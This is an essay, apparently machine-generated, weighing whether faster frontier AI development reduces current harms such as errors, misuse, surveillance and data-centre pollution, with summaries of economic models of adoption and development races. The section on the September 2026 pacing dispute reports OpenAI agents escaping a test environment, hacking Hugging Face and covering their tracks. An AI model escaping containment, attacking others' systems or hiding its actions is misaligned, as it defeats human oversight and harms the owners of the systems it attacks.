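# Whether accelerating frontier AI development reduces harms from current AI systems

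## What the two sides claim

Both sides agree that artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use cause several kinds of harm, but they disagree about the remedy. Many technology executives argue that faster progress is the best remedy, because better models make fewer mistakes and safety is itself an engineering problem. Their critics argue that the harm comes from how companies build and use AI, so the remedies are regulation, organised labour and public control.

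A shopkeeper might ask a chatbot whether a city rule applies to her shop, act on a confident but wrong answer, and be fined. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact. A more capable model might make these errors rarer by getting the rule right or looking it up. A law that made the chatbot's owner pay the fine might also work, since the owner would then have a reason to test the system harder or keep it away from legal questions. Governments do buy AI that disappoints. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that New York City's MyCity programme put millions of dollars of public money into flawed AI, with no tangible benefit to the public.

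### What acceleration means

People use "acceleration" to mean either developing more capable frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) sooner, or putting models of any capability to work faster. A hospital chain that rolls out a two-year-old model across all its wards has accelerated deployment without advancing the frontier. A company can also do the reverse. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, says in The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* that Meta moved the release of its Muse model from April to September 2026 to meet its safety standards.

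The distinction between development and deployment matters for current harm because a model's answers hurt nobody while it stays in the laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*, say that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. The meaning of "acceleration" varies, though. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a paper for the British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) use it to mean growth of the AI sector and quicker deployment, and do not include the capability of frontier models. Pacing, the opposite of accelerating capability, means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable.

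Building models outside the large companies is a separate proposal, and people can favour it without caring about speed. The proposal covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run; fully open models, which also come with their training data, code and methods; and public AI, which public bodies or non-profit partnerships build or run as a public service. Any of these could be a year behind the frontier and still do what its supporters want.

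### Four kinds of current harm

Current harms are the damage people suffer now from AI systems in use or from the work of building them. Sorting these harms into four kinds is useful because a remedy for one may not reduce another.

Errors are cases like the shopkeeper's, where the system does something that neither its owner nor its user wanted.

Misuse is deliberate harm that a person does with an AI system, such as making a sexual image of someone without their consent. US senator Dick Durbin has pushed a bill against such images, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a guide to the rival camps.

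Harms of intended use arise when a system does what its owner wants at someone else's expense. The AI Now Institute points to firms that use intimate personal data to set prices for customers and wages for workers. Job loss is another such harm, and Powell and Jung note that companies have attributed significant layoffs to AI. Surveillance also belongs in this category. In a 2023 statement, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) describes immigrants who face "digital border walls".

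Harms of production occur before anyone uses a system. DAIR lists workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of generative systems, and artists whose work companies take for profit. The AI Now Institute adds that data centres cause pollution and draw on public aquifers for cooling. Elon Musk's company xAI built one in Memphis near historically Black neighbourhoods that already faced elevated cancer and asthma risks.

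These categories overlap. A fake sexual image is misuse by the person who requests it, and arguably also an error by the company whose filter failed to block it. Still, the categories are clear enough to show how much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind.

### Counting total harm

A model that fails less often can still do more damage in all, if people use it more. The arithmetic is simple:

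Total harm = (number of uses × failure rate × average damage per failure) + harm that occurs when the system works as intended

The failure rate is the share of uses in which a system does something harmful or wrong. Misuse counts as failure under this definition, since a model that produces a fake image for a blackmailer has done something harmful even if it followed the request exactly. The last term covers harms of intended use and harms of production, such as a data centre's water use, which occurs whether the answers are right or wrong.

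Tech.eu reported more than 800 million weekly users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in October 2025, citing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that each user asks ten questions a week and 2% of the answers are wrong. This growth in users would then raise the number of wrong answers from 160 million a week to 240 million. To bring it back to 160 million, the failure rate would have to fall by a third, to about 1.33%.

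The ten questions and the 2% cancel out, so the result is the same for any starting rate as long as use per person stays constant. One third is an upper estimate, because the October count was "more than" 800 million and OpenAI's later number covers all its users, perhaps including some who never open ChatGPT.

That is possible. If the failure rate had halved over the same eleven months, the number of failures would have fallen by a quarter, even with the new users. But the number of failures doesn't measure their severity. If people began to trust the system with more serious questions, and the average failure did 20% more damage as a result, the failure rate would have to fall by about 44% to keep total damage from rising.

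Faster progress may well lower the failure rate of AI systems, but it probably also increases their use, since people use good tools more than bad ones. It can also raise the damage per failure. And it makes surveillance and wage-setting systems more effective, which doesn't help the people subjected to them. Neither side can establish which of these effects is largest without measuring them.

### Four arguments for building

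The simplest argument is that better models fail less often. *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this argument to the podcaster Joe Rogan in December 2025. Huang said that recent systems had become "100 times more capable" and that developers had put the extra capacity into reasoning and self-correction. He said models now break a problem into steps, check how certain their answers are, and do more research when certainty is low, which reduces hallucinations.

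This claim concerns only the failure rate, and it depends on companies choosing to use new capability to improve reliability. Zuckerberg argues in The Straits Times that they have reason to, because people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask and labs want to stay out of court. The first reason is sensible when the person harmed by a failure is also the one who picks the product, as with the shopkeeper, who can change chatbots. But a job applicant whom an employer's screening software rejects by mistake can't switch products, and may never learn that software was involved.

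Huang made his other argument earlier, in a 2023 interview that Goldman Sachs published. He said that "we need to accelerate the development of AI as fast as possible" because "safety requires technology". He compared AI with cars, which have become much safer as the technology advanced, and named some safety techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train it towards answers that people judge helpful and acceptable. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model draws on a defined set of documents, so the shopkeeper's chatbot would fetch the city's actual rules before answering. Physics-informed reinforcement learning ties a model to physical principles and constraints.

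Huang's three examples are good, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one Huang draws. Developers can apply all three techniques to a model of a given capability, so the examples support doing more safety engineering soon. The case for developing AI in general "as fast as possible" also requires that such techniques appear mainly as a by-product of the race for capability, or that they work well only on frontier models. Either could be true, but the examples don't show it. Human feedback also has a drawback, because it requires workers to rate and filter the output, and DAIR objects to some of that work.

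Another argument for acceleration is that deployment reveals faults early. In Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes a cycle of putting a model into production, seeing where it fails in use, fixing the faults and starting again. He says that this worked for chatbots and then for programming, and expects it to work for medical records. Deployment can reveal faults that testing misses, because no test suite contains everything that a billion people will ask, but users are exposed to those faults before they are fixed. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Huang's statement, in The Straits Times, that companies should never innovate so fast that they release unsafe products. If the important faults appear only in use, a company cannot know before release that a product is free of them. The two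 positions are compatible only for faults that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as a bad line of code that a programmer spots the same afternoon.

The last argument is about who builds and controls AI. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the dominant vision of AI, autonomous systems that outperform people in one field after another, tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. It points to a long tradition of designing machines to support human cooperation instead. In a similar argument, The New Republic's *How Big Tech Is Ruining the Dream of AI* imagines an assistant that helps someone's mother put useful questions to her neurosurgeon, and blames the industry that such tools still seem out of reach. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, takes a related position. According to Business Standard, he considers AI in the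 hands of a few firms the real danger and broad access the safeguard, though Meta may not openly release its own most powerful models in future.

Having AI built by developers with no advertising or staffing software to sell could reduce the harms it causes when used as intended, because those developers have less reason to make tools that exploit customers or workers. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because blackmailers can download open-weight models as easily as anyone else.

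### The reply: accountability and power

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The DAIR statement was a reply from the researchers behind a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned about large language models. Although they were critics of the industry, they thought the letter focused on the wrong thing.

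They wrote that the harms come from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame from the builders to the artefact. They rejected the idea that AI development follows a fixed path and that the only choice is how fast to go. They called for regulation requiring companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products produce. They also said that the people most affected by the systems, including gig workers, artists and migrants, should have a say.

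AI Now's *Artificial Power* argues that the industry's present course harms the public whether or not the technology works well, because those with power use it on those without, who often can't opt out or seek a remedy when it goes wrong. For example, if employers used software to predict the lowest pay each worker would accept, workers would lose more money as the predictions became more accurate, and reducing hallucinations would not prevent that harm.

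One possible remedy is worker power, meaning workers' ability to shape how AI is built or used through unions, contracts, strikes or collective refusal. AI Now includes worker organising among its main strategies. Another possible remedy is public empowerment, which means giving people affected by AI a say over it through audits, local decisions, campaigns or public deliberation. AI Now's examples include the Netherlands and Chile, where community activism led to a pause in data-centre construction.

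This reply seems hard to rebut for harms of intended use and of production, but it is weaker for errors. A chatbot's owner who faces a fine for each false answer still needs a technical way to reduce false answers, and a better model may provide it. AI Now calls hallucination an "intractable" problem, which is a prediction about engineering and should be judged by test results, regardless of one's views on corporate power. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the broader complaint that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI.

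Both sides also expect the threat of liability to change what companies do. DAIR wants builders to answer for the outputs of their products, and Zuckerberg counts on the fear of legal liability to keep labs careful. They disagree about whether today's law makes that threat credible. Huang, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, says that existing law on product liability and unauthorised entry is enough and that the authorities should apply it first. Durbin and a Republican senator, Josh Hawley, evidently doubt that existing law is enough, since they sponsor a bill that would classify AI systems as products so that injured people can sue.

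### Positions in between

Powell and Jung accept part of the case for acceleration. They agree that European governments face dependence on foreign companies and need some stake in the technology, so growing the sector is "part of the solution", but they object that governments have treated it as the whole solution. They propose what they call directionism, which means steering AI towards particular public goals as ambitiously as governments now pursue investment. The programme includes public purchasing, competition enforcement, incentives for tools that assist workers rather than replace them, and funding for alternatives to frontier models, such as open-source AI.

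Their best evidence concerns what the market builds when nobody steers it. In earlier IPPR work, 85% of AI applications were aimed at general process improvements and only 15% at a specific problem in a specific sector. In healthcare, innovation was concentrated in treatment and administration, with little on prevention. This suggests that faster development would mostly produce more of the same kinds of applications. It doesn't show that steering would do better, and governments have backed many projects that failed.

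Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort people along two axes: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and any effect on the world. They place many AI executives high on the first and low on the second, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing capability as the main way to keep society safe. Others take the bottlenecks seriously but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues favor the remaining quadrant, in which people expect rapid progress and work to reform the institutions that have to absorb it.

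They argue that slowing change can buy valuable time, but that resistance can also preserve an old harm, as when people oppose self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they emphasise resilience, society's capacity to withstand AI's failures and abuses, which they call the most neglected defence. Their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out what it plans to measure. It is persuasive about where to look, but the measurements have not yet been made.

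### The pacing dispute of September 2026

The pace of AI development became a national debate in the United States in September 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) had escaped a secure test environment, hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier companies to slow the pace of improvement. According to The Straits Times, he proposed an independent evaluator inside each frontier company, common safety standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that companies needed to slow down, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing".

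In CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), Huang said companies should develop AI as fast as they can. Nvidia sells the chips that power the industry, and CBS News put the company's value at $5.3 trillion. When asked why the public should trust someone with that interest, Huang replied that Nvidia's success depends on products being deployed safely. President Trump refused to slow down because he feared losing to China. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, thought the labs were free to slow down without a new law.

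Most of this dispute was about future harms. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, and Coxon feared human extinction. Hardly anyone discussed wage-setting software or false answers about city rules. The Hugging Face break-in was a current harm, an error in the sense used above, but people cited it mainly as a sign of worse to come. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei on pacing and with Huang on hallucinations without contradicting themselves.

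Huang's one remark about a present harm counts against speed. In an interview covered by the Israeli daily Globes, in *אפס אחוז שזה יקרה*, Huang called the choice between speed and safe products a false one. On public opposition to data centres, however, Huang apologised that the industry had not talked to local communities earlier, and said the build-out had gone too quickly for companies to deal with them properly.

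### Reducing a harm and outweighing it

Supporters of acceleration often answer complaints about harm by pointing to a benefit. That can be a fair point, but it doesn't address whether acceleration reduces the harm. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 clearly illustrates the difference between providing a benefit and reducing a harm.

The system in the study, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. One questions the patient, another orders tests, and others challenge the emerging diagnosis. The system starts with only the initial complaint and has to ask for everything else. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic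 Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

Much of the accuracy came from the underlying models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a short prompt and no panel, got 78.9% of the hard cases right. This broadly supports the view that better models fail less. But how people set a model up can matter as much as which model they have. Punto Informatico reports that the newer GPT-5.5 got 72% working alone, less than its predecessor, and nearly 87% with the panel.

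The comparison somewhat favors the AI system, because hard cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, and Microsoft tested neither. The consultations were written simulations, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the software playing the patient could make up an answer when the case file didn't contain one. Nobody measured whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

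If the results carried over fully to real hospitals, the generalists would miss 639 of 1,000 hard cases and the system would miss 168. Patients would be far better off, but harm from AI would rise from no missed diagnoses to 168, because humans made all the earlier mistakes. Counting only AI's failures would make this a setback, which is absurd, and that is the best reason for considering benefits too. But the gain would go to the patients. It would not compensate the shopkeeper who was fined or the artist whose pictures went into a training set, and it would not make the next false answer less likely.

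## Economic models of speed and harm

Economists have built several models of how fast society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. The modellers choose the size of the harm themselves, so these models can't be used to estimate how much harm AI does. They are useful for identifying which assumptions imply that speed helps, so that readers can judge whether those assumptions fit a chatbot, a hiring system or a data centre. Whether speed helps in these models depends mostly on how people discover that a system is harmful, whether they can stop using it once they know, and whether the company behind it bears the losses it causes.

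Most of the models are about adoption, meaning how widely people use a technology. Only the race models, described below, deal with how quickly companies advance frontier AI.

### Learning about harm by using AI

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the clearest formal case for speed in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He models a regulator who decides, in each of two periods, how widely people use an AI system, from nobody (0) to everybody (1). Full use brings a benefit b per period, but also causes damage d if the system turns out to be harmful. Gans assumes that d is larger than b, so nobody would want a system they knew to be harmful. The regulator initially believes the system is harmful with probability μ, and values a gain in the second period at only a fraction δ of the same gain in the first.

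Suppose b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. If the regulator can't learn along the way, use is worthwhile when the benefit is at least the expected damage, b ≥ μd, so μ can be at most 1/3.

Gans then adds learning. Harm comes to light only through use, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of people using the system. If everybody uses a harmful system, the regulator is certain to find out and withdraws it, so the second period is worth nothing. If everybody uses it and no harm appears, the system is safe and the second period brings the full benefit. The expected value of full use is therefore

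b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Suppose μ = 0.4. The first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, since the benefit is 1 and the expected damage is 1.2. But there is a 60% chance that the system is safe, and that makes the second period worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. The total is 0.34, so the regulator should release the system to everybody, even though the first period taken alone looks like a bad bet. Full use remains worthwhile as long as μ is at most (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 0.49 with these numbers. (The 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 0.90. That can't be right, because at μ = 0.9 the payoff above is −1.61.)

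The calculation above assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system, but not that anyone can undo the first period's damage, which it counts in full. If withdrawal is impossible, so that use in the second period can't fall below use in the first, the regulator should choose full use only when μ is at most b/((1 + δ)d − δb), or 0.21. Above that limit, a partial start is better. With the same payoffs and μ = 0.3, the regulator should start with about 59% of full use, whereas a regulator who couldn't learn would choose full use. At μ = 0.35, the regulator should start with about 46%, whereas one who couldn't learn would reject the system.

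Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which tests reveal harm without anyone having to use the system. In the table below, an optimist is a regulator who would adopt AI even without learning, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

| How people learn of harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Learning speeds up adoption | It slows an optimist and can speed up a pessimist |
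| Through laboratory tests | Learning makes no difference to first-period adoption | It slows an optimist and makes no difference to a pessimist |

The published version, Gans (2025), keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially when adoption may be reversible. This is a more careful form of Mustafa Suleyman's argument that companies should put models into production and fix what breaks. It supports adopting a given model sooner, but not building the next one sooner. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, some of what people learned about the old one will no longer apply.

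### Trials, tests and hidden harms

In Gans's model, it is best to release a reversible system to everybody or to nobody, because the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to use. That assumption seems wrong for many AI systems. The owner of a chatbot that gives false legal advice, for example, is unlikely to need full release to notice the problem. Suppose that 5% of full use were enough to reveal the harm for certain. At μ = 0.4, a trial of that size would bring expected first-period losses of 0.01 and keep the whole second-period gain of 0.54, for a total of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for full release. Learning from use would still be a reason to release the system, but in a trial rather than to everybody.

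Gans seems to agree in practice. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary for a general audience, he calls for more small-scale experiments that identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar two-stage policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

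With μ = 0.4 and the same benefit and damage, waiting one period for a laboratory test is also better than full release if the test would catch a real harm at least 72% of the time. Whether tests are that good depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects, but it is hard to predict from them how people will change their behaviour around it. For example, a test might show a school that a chatbot explains algebra correctly, but not whether pupils would stop doing their homework.

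Other harms stay hidden even in wide use. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may never know, and the employer sees only the people it hired. If full use reveals a harm only half the time, the expected value of full release at μ = 0.4 falls from 0.34 to −0.02, and the regulator should refuse the system. Gans notes that a pessimist should speed up only if use resolves enough of the uncertainty, and for hidden harms it might not. Audits would help because they make a system's use more informative.

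Gans's model assumes that the regulator stops a harmful system as soon as the harm appears. A real regulator may lack the legal power to do so, or may spend five years in court, during which adoption is effectively irreversible. With the numbers above, irreversibility would lower the highest probability of harm at which full release makes sense from 0.49 to 0.21. The argument for rapid deployment is therefore strongest where regulators are quick and powerful, which weakens the case for combining rapid deployment with weak regulation.

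### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, start from a different assumption about learning and reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, society learns whether a technology is dangerous simply as time passes, however many people use it. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, so waiting provides information without exposing anyone to harm.

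The economy in the model has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. "Disaster" means only that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, so it covers disinformation and mass unemployment as well as worse things. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

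The most discussed result is that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. This holds when the damage is larger than what the new technology produces and grows in proportion to the technology's capability. In a sector that can't switch back, the net damage then grows every year at the technology's growth rate, g, while society discounts the future at a rate ρ. The present value of the damage is one year's net damage divided by (ρ − g). If ρ is 4%, that is about 71 times one year's net damage when g is 2.6%, and 500 times when g is 3.8%. A short delay sacrifices relatively little, because most of the technology's benefits also lie far in the future.

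Acemoglu and Lensman suppose an initial 20% chance of disaster, with half of the sectors using the technology unable to abandon it and damages ranging from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 years at the higher one. I wouldn't put much weight on these timings, because the higher rate, 3.8%, is just below the 4% discount rate, where the discounted sum is most sensitive to growth.

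The result also depends on how damage grows. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement calls for faster adoption when damages are smaller than the technology's output. In their online appendix, they find the same when damages are a fixed amount that doesn't grow with capability. For example, if a chatbot misleads a shopkeeper into breaking a city rule, her fine doesn't depend on how capable the chatbot is, whereas a fraudster's takings from imitating a voice probably do rise as the imitation improves. Acemoglu and Lensman think that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with capability, but their model can't confirm this judgement.

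### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, people learn both by using a technology and by waiting, and some side effects appear only after years of wide use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator and care less about harm to other people. The regulator doesn't know how much the company has learned or how far the company's interests differ from the public's.

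The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale of the technology in each period and adjusts the path of the cap as evidence comes in. The company is free to act as it likes below the cap and pays no tax. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would go if she ran the company with only the information she has.

This works because a company that goes up to the cap is doing what the regulator would have done, while one that stays below it has presumably learned something worrying. Since harm hurts the company less than it hurts the public, news bad enough to slow the company would have slowed a fully informed regulator too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy gives the best guaranteed outcome across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows it to have. They also prove that, among policies with that guarantee,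 it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The proof is general, but it relies on the strong assumption that nobody can ever scale back. A city can quickly switch off its chatbot, and Gans's model shows how much the ability to reverse adoption changes the answer. The limit suits technologies that people can't easily remove. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm. DAIR, which counts traumatised workers and exploited artists among the people AI has harmed, would disagree.

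### Harms that firms do not pay for

The regulators in these models weigh benefits and damage for society as a whole, but companies make most of the real decisions. With Gans's numbers, a company might keep the whole benefit of 1 but bear only a quarter of the damage, or 0.75 out of 3. It would then release the system whatever the probability of harm, since even a system certain to be harmful would earn it 0.25 per period. It would also keep the system running after the harm came to light, while society lost 2 in every period. Discovering the harm early would help nobody unless someone could make the company stop or pay.

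Acemoglu and Lensman rule out that extreme case by assuming that companies bear enough of the damage to withdraw when they can. Adoption is still too fast in their model, and it can happen in the wrong order, with the most harmful uses first. Their example is AI-generated disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector. A single tax on all AI use slows everybody down and leaves the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a rule that lets low-harm sectors choose freely and keeps high-harm sectors out until the technology has proved fairly safe. They show that some version of this rule always improves on leaving companies alone, provided companies in every sector bear less than the full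 damage.

Guerreiro and colleagues identify another problem with taxes on harm. Developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and regulators can't observe what developers believe. A developer that is sure its product is harmless expects to pay no tax, so the tax won't make it more careful before release.

Making companies pay can also discourage useful work. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Some of the lost inventions may have been dangerous, but probably not all of them.

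Some harms that nobody pays for build up slowly. *The AI Skill Trap* models workers who use AI more than is good for society because its price is too low. Their skills decay as they rely on it. After several periods of heavy use, rebuilding those skills is no longer worthwhile, because it would cost more than workers could earn back over the rest of their careers. This can happen without any false statements or misuse. The model also suggests that a harm can be reversible in its first year and irreversible by its fifth, which a two-period model doesn't capture.

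### Races between companies

Competition gives companies another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and w and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

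When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/w. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the team's safety level and e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = w/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − w/(en), or zero if that is negative. With w and e both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces these to zero and 60%.

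This model describes a catastrophe, and its winner-takes-all structure doesn't fit current harms well. Competing chatbots are sold at the same time, and each product's faults harm its own users whether or not its maker is ahead. But companies can have an incentive to skimp on care that takes time even when no catastrophe is at stake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this incentive on people playing a two-player race. Unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe moves. The players risked only their own winnings, and companies may well be less careful when the risk falls on other people.

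An older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), comes closer to describing products already on sale. Teams earn money from intermediate AI products in every round of the race and divide the market in proportion to their speed. In each round, people may find out that a team has been unsafe and stop using its products, so that it earns nothing. If skipping precautions doubled a team's speed, its market share against one careful rival would rise from a half to two thirds. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize at the end of the race, the team would expect to earn less by skipping precautions than by taking them if the chance of being caught exceeded 25%. Detection could therefore reduce harm without a mandated slowdown, but only for harms that customers notice and care about.

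The pacing dispute of September 2026 prompted a new group of models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and whenever the leading company's capability is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, both racing and holding back are equilibria, and at high levels only holding back is. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more information increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other.

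In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only because they fear for their own profits. That assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe that would destroy the companies too. But a false answer about a city rule, or an asthma attack near a data centre, doesn't threaten the whole industry's profits. For harms like these, the companies are effectively in the model's low-risk case, where they race. Voluntary pacing is therefore a poor remedy for current harms, unless the law makes companies lose money over them.

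Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a similar problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three companies compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. When they race, they get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, that stage takes 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%. If only one company slows down, the risk falls much less. These figures come from a scenario based on other people's judgements, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate any real risk.

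Slowing down helps in such a model only if something useful happens in the extra time. Gan (2026) finds in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that the value of delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, halving the danger takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. It would take twice as long if safety research were half as productive. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers where that computing power should come from, since every chip used for safety is unavailable for serving customers or building stronger models. Jensen Huang claims that safety requires technology. He may be right, but safety research and capability research can need the same chips.

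### Applying the models to current harms

The table below applies the three tests from the start of the section to typical cases. The entries are judgements, and individual cases will differ.

| Harm | Does use reveal it? | Can people stop or undo it? | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about a city rule | Usually, once someone acts on it | The owner can withdraw the chatbot, but the fine stands | Little, beyond lost customers |
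| Wrongful rejection by hiring software | Rarely | The employer can drop the software, but the applicant has lost the job | Rarely |
| Fake sexual image | Yes, if the victim learns of it | Nobody can recall every copy | Rarely |
| Software that predicts the lowest acceptable wage | Hard for a single worker to see | New rules or contracts can end it | No, the company gains |
| Pollution from a data centre | Neighbours may notice before anyone uses the model | Illness may be permanent | Only where the law requires it |

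The wage-setting case shows a gap in the models. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner adds up output and subtracts damage for the economy as a whole. If software lowers a worker's pay by a dollar and raises the employer's profit by a dollar, the total doesn't change, so the model counts no harm. A modeller could define damage to include such losses, but the answer would then come from the modeller's view of fairness, not from anything about speed. Waiting or using the software may also reveal nothing new, because everyone involved knows what it is for. Job loss is partly different, since speed itself can matter. If the same number of people lose their jobs over two years instead of ten, more of them compete for vacancies and training places at the same time.

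Harms from producing AI don't fit the learning models either. A data centre pollutes while a company trains a model that nobody has used yet, so a small trial of the finished product wouldn't limit the damage. The results about unpaid costs do apply. A company that doesn't pay for its neighbours' asthma will build too much and too quickly, and competition to build first makes that worse.

Misuse can cause harm that is hard to reverse. A trial may show that a model produces fake sexual images, and the company can then block them, but the images already made will keep circulating. Gans's lower limit of 0.21 is therefore the better guide here, even though the company can withdraw the model.

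The case for rapid use is strongest for ordinary errors. They are often visible, each one often does little damage, and the owner can change or withdraw the system. Even so, in the models, a trial is better than full release when the trial would reveal the problem.

Li Gan borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that helps assess whether building better models sooner would reduce these errors. State hazard builds up with every month that people use a model at its present level of capability, while step hazard comes from building a stronger model. Errors in a chatbot's answers are much more like state hazard. Slower development means more months with the present model, so in the simplest version of Gan's economic model, with a constant state hazard and no step hazard, slowing down only adds exposure. This version puts the technology executives' argument in mathematical form,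 and it assumes that the danger ends when the better model arrives. In Gan's main scenario, the danger instead rises with capability until the end of the dangerous stage, and slowing down helps. For everyday errors, the corresponding question is whether a more capable model fails less often than the one it replaces.

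## Tests of whether more capable models fail less often

To test whether more capable models fail less often, researchers usually give many models the same tasks. They score each model's capability with questions about knowledge and reasoning, and its safety by counting a particular failure, such as making up facts or carrying out a harmful request. If models with higher capability scores also tend to have higher safety scores, then more capable models fail less often, at least in that test.

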